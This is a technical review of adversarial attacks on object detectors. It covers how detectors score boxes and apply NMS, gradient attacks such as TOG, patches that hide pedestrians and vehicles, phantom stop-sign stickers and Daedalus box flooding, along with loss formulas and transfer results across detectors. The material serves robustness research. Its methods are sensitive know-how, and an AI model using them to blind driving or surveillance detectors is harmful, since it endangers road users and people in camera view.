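# Vanishing, fabrication and mislabeling attacks on object detectors, and which of them transfer

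## What a detector outputs and four ways to corrupt it

An object detector is a model that finds and names the objects in an image. It returns a list of boxes, each with a class label, such as "person" or "car", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Self-driving cars, surveillance cameras and robots rely on detectors, and their software often uses only this list.

Small, carefully computed changes to an image can corrupt a detector's output even when a person can't see them. A vanishing attack makes the detector miss objects, a fabrication attack makes it report objects that aren't there, and a mislabeling attack leaves the box in place but changes its label. A box flood is an extreme kind of fabrication attack that fills the output with redundant boxes or slows the system by making it sort through them. A random-output attack is designed to cause any error, not a particular kind. *Benchmarking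 Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini and colleagues, 2026) sorts the published attacks in much the same way.

### From pixels to a list of boxes

YOLOv3 is a good example detector, partly because so many attack papers use it. It predicts boxes at three scales (Redmon and Farhadi, 2018, *YOLOv3*). For an input of 416 by 416 pixels, it divides the image into grids of 13 by 13, 26 by 26 and 52 by 52 cells and predicts three boxes per cell. That makes 10,647 candidate boxes (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2019, *Daedalus*), regardless of what the image contains.

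Each candidate has four numbers for its position and size, one score per class, and an objectness score, which estimates whether the box contains any object. During training, the loss for a candidate with no real object assigned to it depends only on its objectness score, so training doesn't teach the detector to give such candidates a sensible position or class. A candidate over a blank wall can therefore have a high score for "car", and only its low objectness score keeps it out of the output.

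A candidate's confidence is its objectness multiplied by its highest class score. The following example uses invented scores for three of the 10,647 candidates in a picture of one person beside a wall. Candidate A sits on the person, with objectness 0.90 and a "person" score of 0.90, so its confidence is 0.81. Candidate B also sits on the person, 10 pixels to the right of A, with objectness 0.80 and the same "person" score, so its confidence is 0.72. Candidate C sits on the wall. Its highest class score is 0.60, for "car", but its objectness is 0.02, so its confidence is about 0.01.

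The first cut is the confidence threshold, which discards every candidate below a set score. At 0.5 it removes C and keeps A and B. Now the list has two boxes for one person, which is what the next step, non-maximum suppression (NMS), is for. It needs a measure of how far two boxes coincide, and the usual one is intersection over union (IoU): the area the boxes share, divided by the area they cover together. If A and B are each 100 pixels wide and 200 tall, they share 18,000 square pixels and cover 22,000, so their IoU is 0.82. NMS then runs as follows:

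1. Take the surviving boxes of one class and sort them by confidence.
2. Move the top box to the final list.
3. Delete every remaining box of that class whose IoU with it reaches a set limit, say 0.5.
4. Repeat with whatever is left, then go on to the next class.

Here A goes to the final list and B disappears. The output is one box, labeled "person", at 0.81.

YOLOv3 and SSD, another common test subject, are one-stage detectors, which predict boxes and classes in a single pass. Two-stage detectors, chiefly Faster R-CNN, first run a region proposal network that picks out areas likely to contain something, then classify and refine each one. Both kinds normally finish with NMS. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduced DETR, which does not use NMS. DETR produces a fixed number of predictions, many more than a typical image has objects. During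 training, an algorithm pairs each real object with exactly one prediction, and the network must classify all the others as "no object", which is an extra class. Duplicate boxes increase the training loss, so the network learns to avoid them and doesn't need NMS to remove them. DETR also has no separate objectness score, because the "no object" class serves that purpose.

NMS is still common. Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) write in *Ultralytics YOLO26* that most detectors built on convolutional networks, the older standard design for image models, depend on it. Their YOLO26 detector can run without it.

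### How to score the list

The standard accuracy score is mean average precision (mAP), which papers in this area mostly report on a scale from 0 to 100. A predicted box counts as correct if it has the right label and its IoU with the true box passes a threshold, often 0.5. For each class, the evaluator ranks the predicted boxes from the whole test set by confidence and works down the ranking, tracking precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) and recall (the share of real objects found so far). Average precision is the mean precision at evenly spaced levels of recall, and mAP is its mean over all classes.

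Scores from different benchmarks aren't directly comparable. COCO, a benchmark with 80 object classes, averages the score over IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, which lowers the score when boxes are loosely placed. Redmon and Farhadi report that YOLOv3 scores 57.9 on COCO at a threshold of 0.5 and 33.0 on the average. Scores are higher on the older Pascal VOC benchmark, which has 20 classes.

mAP is awkward for studying attacks because, as Winter and colleagues point out, a fall in mAP shows that the output got worse but not how. Missed objects, phantom objects and wrong names all lower the score. Redmon and Farhadi had already complained that only the rank order within each class matters to the score. So if a detector finds every real object first, an attack could add any number of false boxes ranked below them without lowering mAP.

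### The four failures in miniature

The detector's output for the picture of the person beside the wall can be wrong in each of the four ways, with the threshold and the NMS limit both at 0.5.

| Attack | What changes | Final list |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | "person" 0.81 |
| Vanishing | Objectness falls to 0.30 on A and 0.25 on B | Empty |
| Fabrication | Objectness rises to 0.90 on C | "person" 0.81, and "car" 0.54 on the wall |
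| Mislabeling | On A and B, "person" falls to 0.10 and "dog" rises to 0.85 | "dog" 0.77, in the person's box |
| Box flood | A and B shrink to 8 by 16 pixels around their own centers | "person" 0.81 and "person" 0.72, side by side |

In the last row, the shrunken boxes no longer overlap, so NMS keeps both, and one person gets two boxes. An attack that shrinks thousands of candidate boxes this way can flood the output, provided it also raises their confidence above the threshold.

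If a vanishing attack suppresses only A, B becomes the top box, NMS keeps it, and the detector still reports a person at 0.72. A vanishing attack therefore has to suppress every strong candidate on the object, while a fabrication attack needs only one candidate, anywhere in the image, to cross the threshold. Mislabeling is the most demanding. For every strong candidate over the object, it must keep the box in place and its objectness high while making the new label replace the old one as the top-scoring class. If the attack relabels only A, the final list contains a dog and a person in nearly the same spot, because NMS compares boxes only within a class.

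### What the attacker knows and may change

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the detector's weights and can compute gradients through it. In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither the weights nor the gradients, but can compute the attack on a surrogate, a detector whose weights are available, and then try the altered image on the target. The attack transfers if the target also fails, but it transfers with the same effect only if the target fails in the way the attacker intended. For example, a vanishing attack transfers without the same effect if the target labels a cyclist as a horse instead of missing the cyclist.

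A mislabeling attack is targeted if the attacker chooses the new label and untargeted if any wrong label will do. The word "targeted" does not refer to the target detector. Some authors use it more broadly for any attack with a specified failure, including vanishing and fabrication.

The perturbation budget limits how much the image may change. Most often it caps the change to any single pixel, and at the usual setting of 8 brightness levels out of 255 the change is hard to see. Budgets can be hard to compare across papers because attacks apply them differently. Winter and colleagues found that one attack strictly caps the change in the finished image and another limits only the change at each step, while a third, run with a budget of 5, changed pixels by as much as 7. An adversarial patch is instead limited in area. It is a visible pattern, printed or pasted into the scene, that may look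 like anything but covers only a small part of it.

### Training in reverse

Several early attacks on detectors went after the region proposal network and so could not run on one-stage models at all. A group at Georgia Tech found a formulation that works on both kinds and covers every goal except the box flood. Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *TOG*, published it in April 2020 and described it as the training process in reverse. (The name stands for Targeted adversarial Objectness Gradient.) Training holds the images fixed and adjusts the weights, step by step, until the output matches the right answer. The attack holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image until the output matches a wrong answer of the attacker's choosing:

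$$x'_{t+1} = \Pi_{x,\epsilon}\left( x'_t - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left( \nabla_{x'_t} L^*(x'_t, O^*; W) \right) \right)$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $x'_t$ the altered image after $t$ steps, $W$ the frozen weights, $O^*$ the output the attacker wants and $L^*$ a loss that measures how far the detector's output is from $O^*$. The gradient shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would reduce the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi$ then clips any pixel that has moved more than the budget $\epsilon$ from its original value back to that limit. Chow and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about 8 levels out of 255, and used ten steps with $\alpha$ at 0.008. A pixel that moves in the same direction every time reaches its limit on the fourth step.

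What distinguishes one goal from another is the choice of $O^*$ and $L^*$. The starting point is YOLOv3's own training loss, which has four parts:

$$L = L_{\mathrm{obj}} + \lambda_{\mathrm{noobj}} L_{\mathrm{noobj}} + \lambda_{\mathrm{loc}} L_{\mathrm{loc}} + L_{\mathrm{prob}}$$

The first part rewards high objectness on candidates responsible for a real object, and the second rewards low objectness on the rest. The third compares box positions and sizes, and the fourth class scores. The two $\lambda$ factors are weights.

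For vanishing, the desired output is an empty scene, and the attack lowers the loss against it. Chow and colleagues used the full loss in April, while *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, a second paper from that July by Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), used the objectness loss alone. The two are equivalent on YOLOv3. No candidate is responsible for an object in an empty scene, so the first, third and fourth parts of the full loss are zero. The remaining second part pushes every objectness score toward zero, and its weight makes no difference because the attack uses only the sign of the gradient.

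The two papers define fabrication differently. The July version keeps the vanishing attack's empty scene and objectness loss but reverses the sign, so each step raises the loss and pushes objectness up on every candidate. The April version instead raises the full loss against the detector's original output. This pushes objectness up on background candidates, but it also pushes objectness down on the real objects, moves their boxes and scrambles their labels. The July paper gives practically the same formula for its random-output attack. A "TOG fabrication" result can therefore come from an attack designed to create phantom objects or from one designed only to move the output away from the detector's original.

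Both papers set up mislabeling the same way. The desired output is the original set of boxes with new labels, and the attack lowers the full loss toward that output. The objectness and position terms keep the boxes in place while the class term changes the labels. The attacker could pick any wrong label, and Chow and colleagues tested two ways of choosing one. The most-likely target is the wrong class that the detector already scores highest on that object, perhaps "dog" for a cat. The least-likely target is the class it scores lowest.

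### What full access achieves

In the July paper, which has the fuller set of results, Chow and colleagues attacked five detectors on the 4,952 test images of Pascal VOC, again with a budget of 0.031 and ten steps. They computed each attack on the same detector they tested it on. The two YOLOv3 models have different backbones (the network that extracts features from the image), and the two SSD models have different input resolutions.

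| Detector | No attack | Vanishing | Fabrication | Mislabeling, most-likely | Mislabeling, least-likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (Darknet53) | 83.43 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 3.15 | 2.80 |
| YOLOv3 (MobileNetV1) | 71.84 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 2.67 | 1.60 |
| SSD300 | 76.11 | 5.54 | 0.57 | 2.53 | 1.44 |
| SSD512 | 79.83 | 6.23 | 0.50 | 2.53 | 1.20 |
| Faster R-CNN | 67.37 | 0.14 | 1.24 | 2.14 | 1.44 |

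All twenty attacks leave the detector close to useless. The small differences between them don't support ranking the attack goals, because vanishing is the weakest attack on the SSD models and the strongest on Faster R-CNN. The April figures for the larger YOLOv3 model are 0.31 for vanishing, 1.41 for fabrication, and 4.58 and 1.73 for the two kinds of mislabeling. The vanishing scores are nearly identical, as one would expect from two attacks that are the same in substance.

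Since mAP doesn't distinguish these failures, Chow and colleagues also counted boxes on three of the detectors. Vanishing cut the number of detected objects at every confidence threshold they tried, fabrication raised it drastically, and mislabeling left it almost unchanged. The attacks worked as intended except in the choice of label. With the least-likely target, nearly every object got a wrong label, but fewer than 80% got the one the attacker had picked, even though the attacker had the detector's weights.

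Newer designs are no safer from an attacker with full access. Yahn, Tekin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*, built vanishing and fabrication attacks, but no mislabeling attack, for DETR-style detectors and tested them on twelve models. A standard DETR fell from 42.1 mAP on COCO to 4.5 under vanishing and 9.8 under fabrication. Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Corrupting Attention*, reduced the same DETR to 0.97 with a budget of 8/255 and ten steps. Their method does not use the detector's output. It scrambles the model's attention, the mechanism by which each part of the image draws on information from the others, and the detections collapse as a result, which makes it a random-output attack. Random noise of the same size left DETR at 39.9, so the damage comes almost entirely from the direction of the change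 rather than its size.

Researchers don't seriously dispute that an attacker with full access to a detector can make it miss objects, report nonexistent ones or assign wrong labels. The open question is which of these failures an attacker can still cause without ever having had the detector's weights.

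## The case that erasing objects transfers best

An attacker without a copy of the target detector has to build the attack on a surrogate and rely on it working on the target too. Erasing an object seems the easiest attack to transfer, because the scores of the boxes on it only have to fall below the confidence threshold, by any amount and for any reason.

A made-up example shows why this should help. Suppose a pattern cuts a person's confidence score on the surrogate from 0.81 to 0.05, and an unseen detector responds only half as strongly, so its score falls to 0.43. With a detection threshold of 0.5, both detectors miss the person. The erasing attack still works at half strength, which a mislabeling attacker can't count on.

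The attacker also needs to know very little about the target, because every detector has a way to treat a region as empty. YOLOv3 gives it a low objectness score, Faster R-CNN's proposal network doesn't pass it on, and DETR predicts the "no object" class. A pattern that destroys the evidence for a person should push all three toward that result, whatever classes the target was trained on and however it encodes its boxes.

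A vanishing attack has to suppress every strong candidate on the object, and *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (Wu, Lim and colleagues, 2019) gives this as the reason detectors are hard to fool. The usual reply is that all those candidates cover the same part of the image, so a pattern lying on the object acts on all of them at once. In the paper's maps of YOLOv2's objectness scores, the scores dropped wherever a patched person stood. Researchers have studied whether the same thing happens on detectors that weren't used to make the pattern, mostly with visible patches that hide people.

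### Training a pattern to suppress scores

Researchers want a single pattern that works on any person in any picture, so they train it on many images. In each round, a detector finds the people and a program pastes the current pattern over each one, randomly varying its size, position, angle and brightness. The program then runs the detector on the altered images and adjusts the pattern to lower the detector's scores. The random variation keeps the pattern from depending on one exact placement.

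Methods differ mainly in which scores they lower. AdvPatch, a person-hiding patch that Simen Thys and colleagues published in 2019, worked best when it lowered only the highest objectness score in the image. Wu and colleagues instead add up a penalty over all the candidates:

$$L_{\mathrm{obj}}(P) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta, I} \sum_i \max\{ S_i(R_\theta(I, P)) + 1,\ 0 \}^2$$

Here $P$ is the pattern, $I$ is a training image, and $R_\theta$ is the step that pastes the pattern with random variations $\theta$. $S_i$ is the raw score of candidate $i$, and a positive score means the detector has detected an object. A candidate with a score of 2 adds 9 to the loss, one at 0 adds 1, and one below −1 adds nothing. Training therefore concentrates on the strongest candidates and is unaffected by those already well below the threshold of 0.

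For Faster R-CNN, $S_i$ comes from the region proposal network, so the attack does not involve the class labels. For one-stage detectors, Wu and colleagues use the strength of the "person" class as $S_i$. To train on an ensemble of detectors, they sum the same loss over all of them.

### The Invisibility Cloak study

Wu and colleagues trained patches on 10,000 COCO images containing people and tested each one on detectors it had not been trained on. The scores below are average precision for the "person" class. The two versions of Faster R-CNN use different features to propose regions. The ensemble consists of YOLOv2, YOLOv3 and a retrained copy of the second Faster R-CNN.

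| Patch | Faster R-CNN (C4) | Faster R-CNN (FPN) | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7 | 82.2 | 63.6 | 81.6 |
| Random pattern | 53.0 | 59.8 | 52.0 | 70.0 |
| Plain grey | 45.9 | 50.0 | 48.0 | 65.6 |
| Trained on Faster R-CNN (C4) | 24.5 | 31.4 | 37.9 | 57.6 |
| Trained on Faster R-CNN (FPN) | 20.9 | 23.5 | 22.6 | 40.2 |
| Trained on YOLOv2 | 21.1 | 21.5 | 10.7 | 18.1 |
| Trained on YOLOv3 | 28.3 | 31.5 | 20.0 | 17.8 |
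| Trained on the ensemble | 21.1 | 24.2 | 13.4 | 29.8 |

Every trained patch beats both controls on every detector. The YOLOv2 patch is the most impressive, since it hurts YOLOv3 almost as much as YOLOv3's own patch does and also badly hurts both versions of Faster R-CNN. Transfer from Faster R-CNN to YOLO is weaker, with the first Faster R-CNN patch leaving YOLOv3 at 57.6, only 8 points below plain grey. The ensemble does no better than the YOLOv2 patch on any of the four detectors.

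The patches also worked on six further detectors with other backbones or designs, and on images from Pascal VOC and the INRIA person dataset, even when the detectors were trained on VOC and the patches on COCO. Results were weaker in the real world, where sweatshirts printed with the YOLOv2 pattern hid their wearer from YOLOv2 about half the time and transferred poorly to other detectors.

A control experiment by Wu and colleagues counts against the idea that any loss of evidence is enough to erase an object. They photographed people holding printed posters, one of which was the YOLOv2 pattern upside down. The upside-down pattern has the same colors and texture as the original and covers as much of the body, but it performed poorly. They concluded that the patterns exploit specialized behavior that the detector has learned. If so, a pattern transfers because two detectors have learned similar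 behavior, and another detector may not have learned it.

### What T-SEA added

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *T-SEA*, tried to improve the transfer of patterns trained on a single surrogate. They reasoned that a pattern can overfit to its surrogate just as a network can overfit to its training data, so the usual remedies for overfitting should help. Their method slightly varies the training images and blanks out random squares of the pattern, so that the effect doesn't depend on any one area. It also randomly rescales the output of blocks inside the detector, so each pass runs through a slightly different model. They call this self-ensembling, because one detector is used in place of many.

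The tests used 288 INRIA images and treated each detector's output on the clean image as correct, so an unpatched image scores 100. With YOLOv2 as the surrogate, AdvPatch lowered the average score of seven unseen detectors to 36.46, and T-SEA lowered it to 9.16. T-SEA did better than AdvPatch with all eight surrogates, but the choice of surrogate mattered a great deal. With the small YOLOv3-tiny model as the surrogate, the other detectors still averaged 47.93.

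Self-ensembling accounts for only part of the gain. Huang and colleagues had first changed AdvPatch's learning-rate schedule and made the patch smaller during training, and those two adjustments alone lowered the average from 36.46 to 16.59, nearly three quarters of the total gain. A separate test on YOLOv5 gives better evidence for the overfitting idea. Varying the images made the pattern fit the surrogate less closely, so the attack on YOLOv5 itself weakened and the score rose from 13.39 to 18.47. The attack worked better on unseen detectors, where the average fell from 48.25 to 42.42.

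Both studies are now history. They tested convolutional detectors, most of which have since had several successors, and T-SEA's main results concern only people.

### Newer detectors and newer patterns

The most detailed recent test is in *AdvSerial* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, July 2026), which trained clothing textures to hide pedestrians from cameras mounted above a road. The textures cover about 85% of the body, much more than the earlier patches, and were trained on animated 3D figures as well as flat images. The success rate is roughly the share of people the detector fails to report correctly.

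| Surrogate | Target | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | YOLOv2 | 87.05% |
| YOLO models | Faster R-CNN | 3.81–29.90% |
| YOLO models | Deformable DETR | 16.19–61.90% |
| Deformable DETR | YOLO models | 74.10–74.67% |

Erasure transfers well within the YOLO family and from Deformable DETR, a later variant of the DETR transformer, to YOLO, but poorly from YOLO to Faster R-CNN. In the same study, plain white, plain gray and random textures reached 5.5% to 6.3% on Faster R-CNN, so the worst YOLO texture may have done no better than ordinary clothing.

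This also contradicts the older work, where YOLOv2 patches transferred very well to Faster R-CNN. Wu and colleagues found Faster R-CNN a weak surrogate for attacking YOLO, but in T-SEA it was the second-best surrogate of the eight. These three studies don't support a consistent rule about which detector makes a good surrogate.

The Faster R-CNN figure is uncertain. A separate comparison in *AdvSerial* gives a success rate of 79.24% on Faster R-CNN for a texture trained on YOLOv2, which contradicts the maximum of 29.90% for all YOLO textures. The paper does not explain the difference. The comparison may have used a texture trained on Faster R-CNN, though its caption gives YOLOv2 as the surrogate throughout.

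Newer YOLO models are more resistant. With the YOLOv2 texture, YOLOv8n still detected 63.81% of people, YOLOv10n 67.05% and YOLOv12n 92.38%. The older T-SEA patch had almost no effect, and all three models still detected more than 94% of people. The comparison puts T-SEA at a disadvantage because its designers trained it on flat photographs and here it appeared on clothing seen from above, but a real attacker would face the same problem.

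Other work from 2026 is more favorable to erasure. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested patches on eight detectors, from YOLOv2 to YOLOv9 and Faster R-CNN. On INRIA, every combination of surrogate and target scored below 45, on a scale where 100 means no effect. However, the text and the table disagree about which axis lists the targets. The YOLOv2 column, where every score is 1.15 or less, could therefore mean either that a patch trained on YOLOv2 defeats all the detectors or that a patch trained on any of them defeats YOLOv2. The paper also has no unoptimized patch for comparison.

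Attacks can also hide vehicles from detectors. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) alters the appearance of the vehicle itself, using patterns computed on Faster R-CNN and ViTDet, a transformer-based detector. On detectors not used to compute the patterns, average precision at an IoU of 0.5 fell by at least 47.1%.

In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) scored all the classes in COCO rather than just one. They trained on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN together, which left SSD as the only unseen detector. SSD's mAP was 32.08 with their patch, against 52.07 to 56.89 with white, gray or noise patches. When they removed the class-label term from the loss, it fell slightly further, to 30.29. The difference is small, but it fits the claim that an attacker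 doesn't need the labels to erase objects.

An attack's success can depend as much on the setting as on the detector. *MotionPatch* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026) placed animated pedestrians in 3D reconstructions of real driving scenes, where people move and other objects partly hide them. Even with full access to the detector, the AdvPatch method succeeded only 23.45% of the time on average across three detectors and three driving datasets. Transfer rates measured by pasting square patches onto INRIA photographs are therefore weak evidence of how well an attack would work on a street.

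### How much a random patch would do

A patch on someone's chest must do some of its damage just by covering the chest, and testing a random or plain patch of the same size shows how much. Three tests allow a fairly direct comparison, because each used a patch trained on YOLOv2 and also reported results for a random one. In the third, *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) retested the T-SEA patch on eight other datasets. The last column divides the loss from the random patch by the loss from the trained one.

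| Test | Target | No patch | Random patch | Trained patch | Random patch's share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, COCO | Faster R-CNN (FPN) | 82.2 | 59.8 | 21.5 | 37% |
| T-SEA, INRIA | Faster R-CNN | 100 | 63.41 | 16.38 | 44% |
| Cao and colleagues, eight datasets | Faster R-CNN | 100 | 82.50 | 53.39 | 38% |
| Wu and colleagues, COCO | YOLOv3 | 81.6 | 70.0 | 18.1 | 18% |
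| T-SEA, INRIA | YOLOv3 | 100 | 75.80 | 4.48 | 25% |
| Cao and colleagues, eight datasets | YOLOv3 | 100 | 87.61 | 32.22 | 18% |

Covering the person accounts for about two fifths of the apparent transfer to Faster R-CNN and about a fifth of the transfer to YOLOv3. The rest comes from the trained pattern, so the transfer is real, but reporting only the clean and attacked scores overstates it. The retest also shows how much T-SEA's figures depended on INRIA, where the score on Faster R-CNN was 16.38, compared with 53.39 on the other datasets.

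The control matters more under a stricter count. Cao and colleagues point out that mAP also falls when a patch shrinks a box or breaks it into several, even though a car would still brake for a person with a badly drawn box. They therefore count an image as a success only if at least one person in it has no predicted box touching them. By that test, the YOLOv2-trained T-SEA patch succeeds on Faster R-CNN in 26.03% of images and a random patch succeeds in 23.07%, so nearly all of the erasure that T-SEA appeared to transfer in this pairing disappears.

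That pairing transfers unusually poorly, though. In the same test, T-SEA patches trained on five other detectors scored between 41% and 48% on Faster R-CNN. Cao and colleagues reached 47.46% when transferring from YOLOv2 with their own method, which lowers a candidate's score and its overlap with the person at the same time. Complete disappearance therefore does transfer at least some of the time.

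The evidence for transfer between classes is the weakest. Wu and colleagues trained patches to hide people, buses and horses, and tried each on all 20 classes of Pascal VOC. Average precision over the classes was about 75 with no patch, 18 with a plain grey patch, 16 with the horse patch, 15 with the bus patch and 5 with the person patch. The bus and horse patches were therefore only slightly more effective than plain grey. On horses, the grey patch lowered average precision more (to 22.7) than the patch trained to hide horses (to 27.9). Only the person patch clearly transferred across classes, and Wu and colleagues suggest that this may be because people appear alongside most other objects in the training images.

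In recent papers, trained patterns mostly do more damage than untrained controls. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams*, a 2026 paper on patterns made of colored cells, has perhaps the fairest control, a random arrangement of cells in the same colors. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026), trained patches cut mAP from 34.15 to between 6.38 and 13.50 in one setting, and control patches generally did less damage. In *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026), Zhu, Ming and colleagues attacked detectors that combine visible and infrared images. A random patch lowered YOLOv8's score only from 84.09 to 80.07 on one set of drone photographs.

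These controls help separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of covering the object, but they can't show whether erasure transfers better than fabrication or mislabeling. The Invisibility Cloak study, T-SEA and AdvSerial show that patterns trained to suppress detections can transfer, but none of them also trained a fabrication or mislabeling pattern and tested it on the same images and detectors.

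A fair comparison would also have to account for the effect of covering the person. A grey rectangle hides some people from almost any detector, but it rarely makes a detector label a person as a bus. Covering therefore gives erasure an advantage when the attacker carries a poster, but not when the attacker is limited to faint changes, as in TOG's vanishing attack, because those changes cover nothing.

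## The case for adding false boxes: phantom objects and floods of boxes

Attackers add false boxes for two reasons. Some want a few believable phantoms, such as a stop sign on a bare wall, because a driving system might act on them. Others want thousands of boxes, either to bury the real detections or to slow the software until its output comes too late. Both kinds of attack work when the attacker has full access to the detector. There is little evidence that phantoms work on unseen detectors, and most of the evidence on floods suggests that they don't.

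No research group appears to argue that fabrication transfers better than every other attack goal. The case for this claim rests on how detectors work and on a few scattered results.

### Why a phantom might transfer

A phantom object appears if just one of YOLOv3's 10,647 candidate boxes crosses the confidence threshold, so an attacker who doesn't care where it appears has thousands of chances to create one.

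Resemblance should help too. Detectors trained on similar photographs all learn to recognize stop signs, so a pattern with the right features should raise the "stop sign" score on all of them. A full-size color photograph of a stop sign would fool almost any detector, but it would also fool people, which makes it a counterfeit sign rather than an adversarial pattern. The attacker wants a pattern that people ignore, and the less it looks like a real stop sign, the more it probably depends on quirks of the surrogate.

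But a phantom's score has to rise from near zero to above the detection threshold. Suppose a pattern raises a candidate on a blank wall from 0.01 to 0.81 on the surrogate, and an unseen detector responds half as strongly. The score there reaches only 0.41, so with a threshold of 0.5 the detector reports nothing. In the earlier example, an erasing pattern did work at half strength, lowering a person's score from 0.81 to 0.43. Both results depend on the threshold. At 0.25, the usual default for YOLOv5, the detector would report both the phantom and the person, so the phantom would transfer and the erasure would fail.

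### Phantom signs and phantom animals

In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) described a "creation attack", in which stickers cause YOLOv2 to report stop signs that aren't there. The optimization places the sticker at random positions in a scene and first raises a candidate box's confidence. Once that passes 0.2, it raises the probability of "stop sign" instead. Their copy of YOLOv2 kept any box for which the product of these two scores exceeded 0.1, so a box confidence of 0.2 and a class probability above 50% were enough.

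To make a detector report stop signs that weren't there, Eykholt and colleagues put several copies of a sticker on a cupboard and an office wall and filmed them from within 10 feet. YOLOv2 reported stop signs in 25% to 79% of the frames, depending on the video. The researchers called these results preliminary because they had spent much less time on this attack than on hiding real signs. It was also more sensitive than the hiding attack to the size of the stickers, their surroundings and the movement of the camera.

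Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Seeing isn't Believing*, tried to create a phantom object that persists as a car approaches. A poster fills few pixels from far away and many from close up, so one pattern rarely works at both distances. They therefore nested one pattern inside another. From a distance, the whole poster acts on the part of YOLOv3 that finds small objects, and from nearby, the center alone acts on that same part. Minimizing the loss raises the box confidence at the grid cell where the poster appears and pushes the class scores there toward the chosen object.

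On a cloudy day, Zhao and colleagues' 60-centimeter poster produced a phantom stop sign in over 98% of frames at 5 to 10 meters, at every angle up to 60 degrees. From straight on, the rate stayed above 80% out to 25 meters. On a sunny day it dropped quickly beyond 15 meters, which they attributed to reflections. Their hiding attack, by contrast, worked best from far away and at wide angles. This makes sense, because distance and a slanted view blur the details that a phantom needs and also make a real sign harder to detect.

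A sticker or a poster is visible, but a faint change to the whole image can also create a phantom. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Object-fabrication Targeted Attack for Object Detection*, designed an attack of this kind that works even on images with no objects in them. It starts from a guide image that contains, say, a dog. The attacker runs the guide image through the detector and records its internal features, then changes the victim image until its own features match. The loss is

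$$L = \frac{1}{HW} \sum_{i} \lVert w_i \, (a_i - g_i) \rVert^2$$

where $g_i$ and $a_i$ are channel $i$ of the features of the guide image and the altered image, and $H$ and $W$ are the height and width of the feature map. The weights $w_i$ are large for channels that raise the "dog" score and for places where the guide image activates the network strongly. Without them, the attack would also copy the background of the guide image.

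Zhang and colleagues attacked 1,000 COCO images with eight target objects, at a confidence threshold of 0.5. The table gives the average success rate for each limit on how much any pixel could change, in brightness levels out of 255.

| Budget | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8% | 48.3% |
| 8 | 8.0% | 96.1% |
| 12 | 26.6% | 99.6% |
| 16 | 42.1% | 99.8% |
| 20 | 51.0% | 99.9% |

At the usual budget of 8, the attack nearly always works on YOLOv5 but rarely on Faster R-CNN, even though the attacker has the weights of both. Targeting the features works much better than targeting the output. At a budget of 16, a version of TOG that directly raised the objectness and the chosen class score reached only 17.2% on Faster R-CNN and 0.2% on YOLOv5.

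The attack also gives the resemblance argument some support. Zhang and colleagues computed single perturbations that each work on many images, and the rough outline of the target object is visible in these perturbations. When added to 200 new images, they created the target object 42.6% of the time on Faster R-CNN and 78.8% on YOLOv5. However, this test did not include new detectors, and Zhang and colleagues left black-box attacks to future work.

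The other black-box figures are little help in estimating how often phantoms transfer. Eykholt and colleagues tested an unseen Faster R-CNN, but only with their patterns for hiding a stop sign. A full poster hid the sign in 85.9% of frames indoors and 40.2% outdoors, and stickers hid it in 58.9% and 18.9%. That Faster R-CNN had a default threshold of 0.8, which makes hiding easier and would have made a phantom very hard to produce. Zhao and colleagues report success rates of up to 90% indoors and 72% outdoors on three unseen detectors, SSD, R-FCN and Mask R-CNN. Those are the best results from a study of both hiding and appearing attacks, so they don't establish a rate for phantoms.

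### How Daedalus floods the output

To flood the output with false boxes, an attack has to get them past both the confidence threshold and NMS. Daedalus, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019, does this by raising the confidence of the candidate boxes and shrinking them until they overlap too little for NMS to delete them.

The boxes can partly overlap and still survive. If two overlapping boxes have the same height, a width of $s$, and centers a horizontal distance $d$ apart, their IoU is $(s-d)/(s+d)$, which is below 0.5 when $s < 3d$. Neighboring cells on YOLOv3's finest grid are 8 pixels apart, so two boxes centered in neighboring cells both survive if they are narrower than 24 pixels.

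Wang and colleagues compared three losses. All of them push confidence toward 1, and they differ in how they reduce overlap. One directly minimizes the IoU of every pair of boxes in a class. Another shrinks the boxes and pushes their centers apart. The simplest only shrinks them:

$$f_3 = \frac{1}{|\Lambda|} \sum_{\lambda \in \Lambda} \mathbb{E}_{i} \left\{ \left[ b_i^0 \max(p_i) - 1 \right]^2 + \left( \frac{b_i^w b_i^h}{W H} \right)^2 \right\}$$

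Here $\Lambda$ is the set of classes under attack, and $i$ runs over the boxes whose top class is $\lambda$. The first term is zero when a box's confidence, $b_i^0 \max(p_i)$, is 1. The second term is the square of the fraction of the image that the box covers.

The comparison used ten COCO images. The last three columns give the share of images on which the attack cut its loss by the required amount.

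| What the loss reduces | Time per image | 50% cut | 70% cut | 90% cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IoU of every pair | 2,376 s | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| Box area and closeness of centers | 1,549 s | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| Box area only | 1,337 s | 100% | 70% | 40% |

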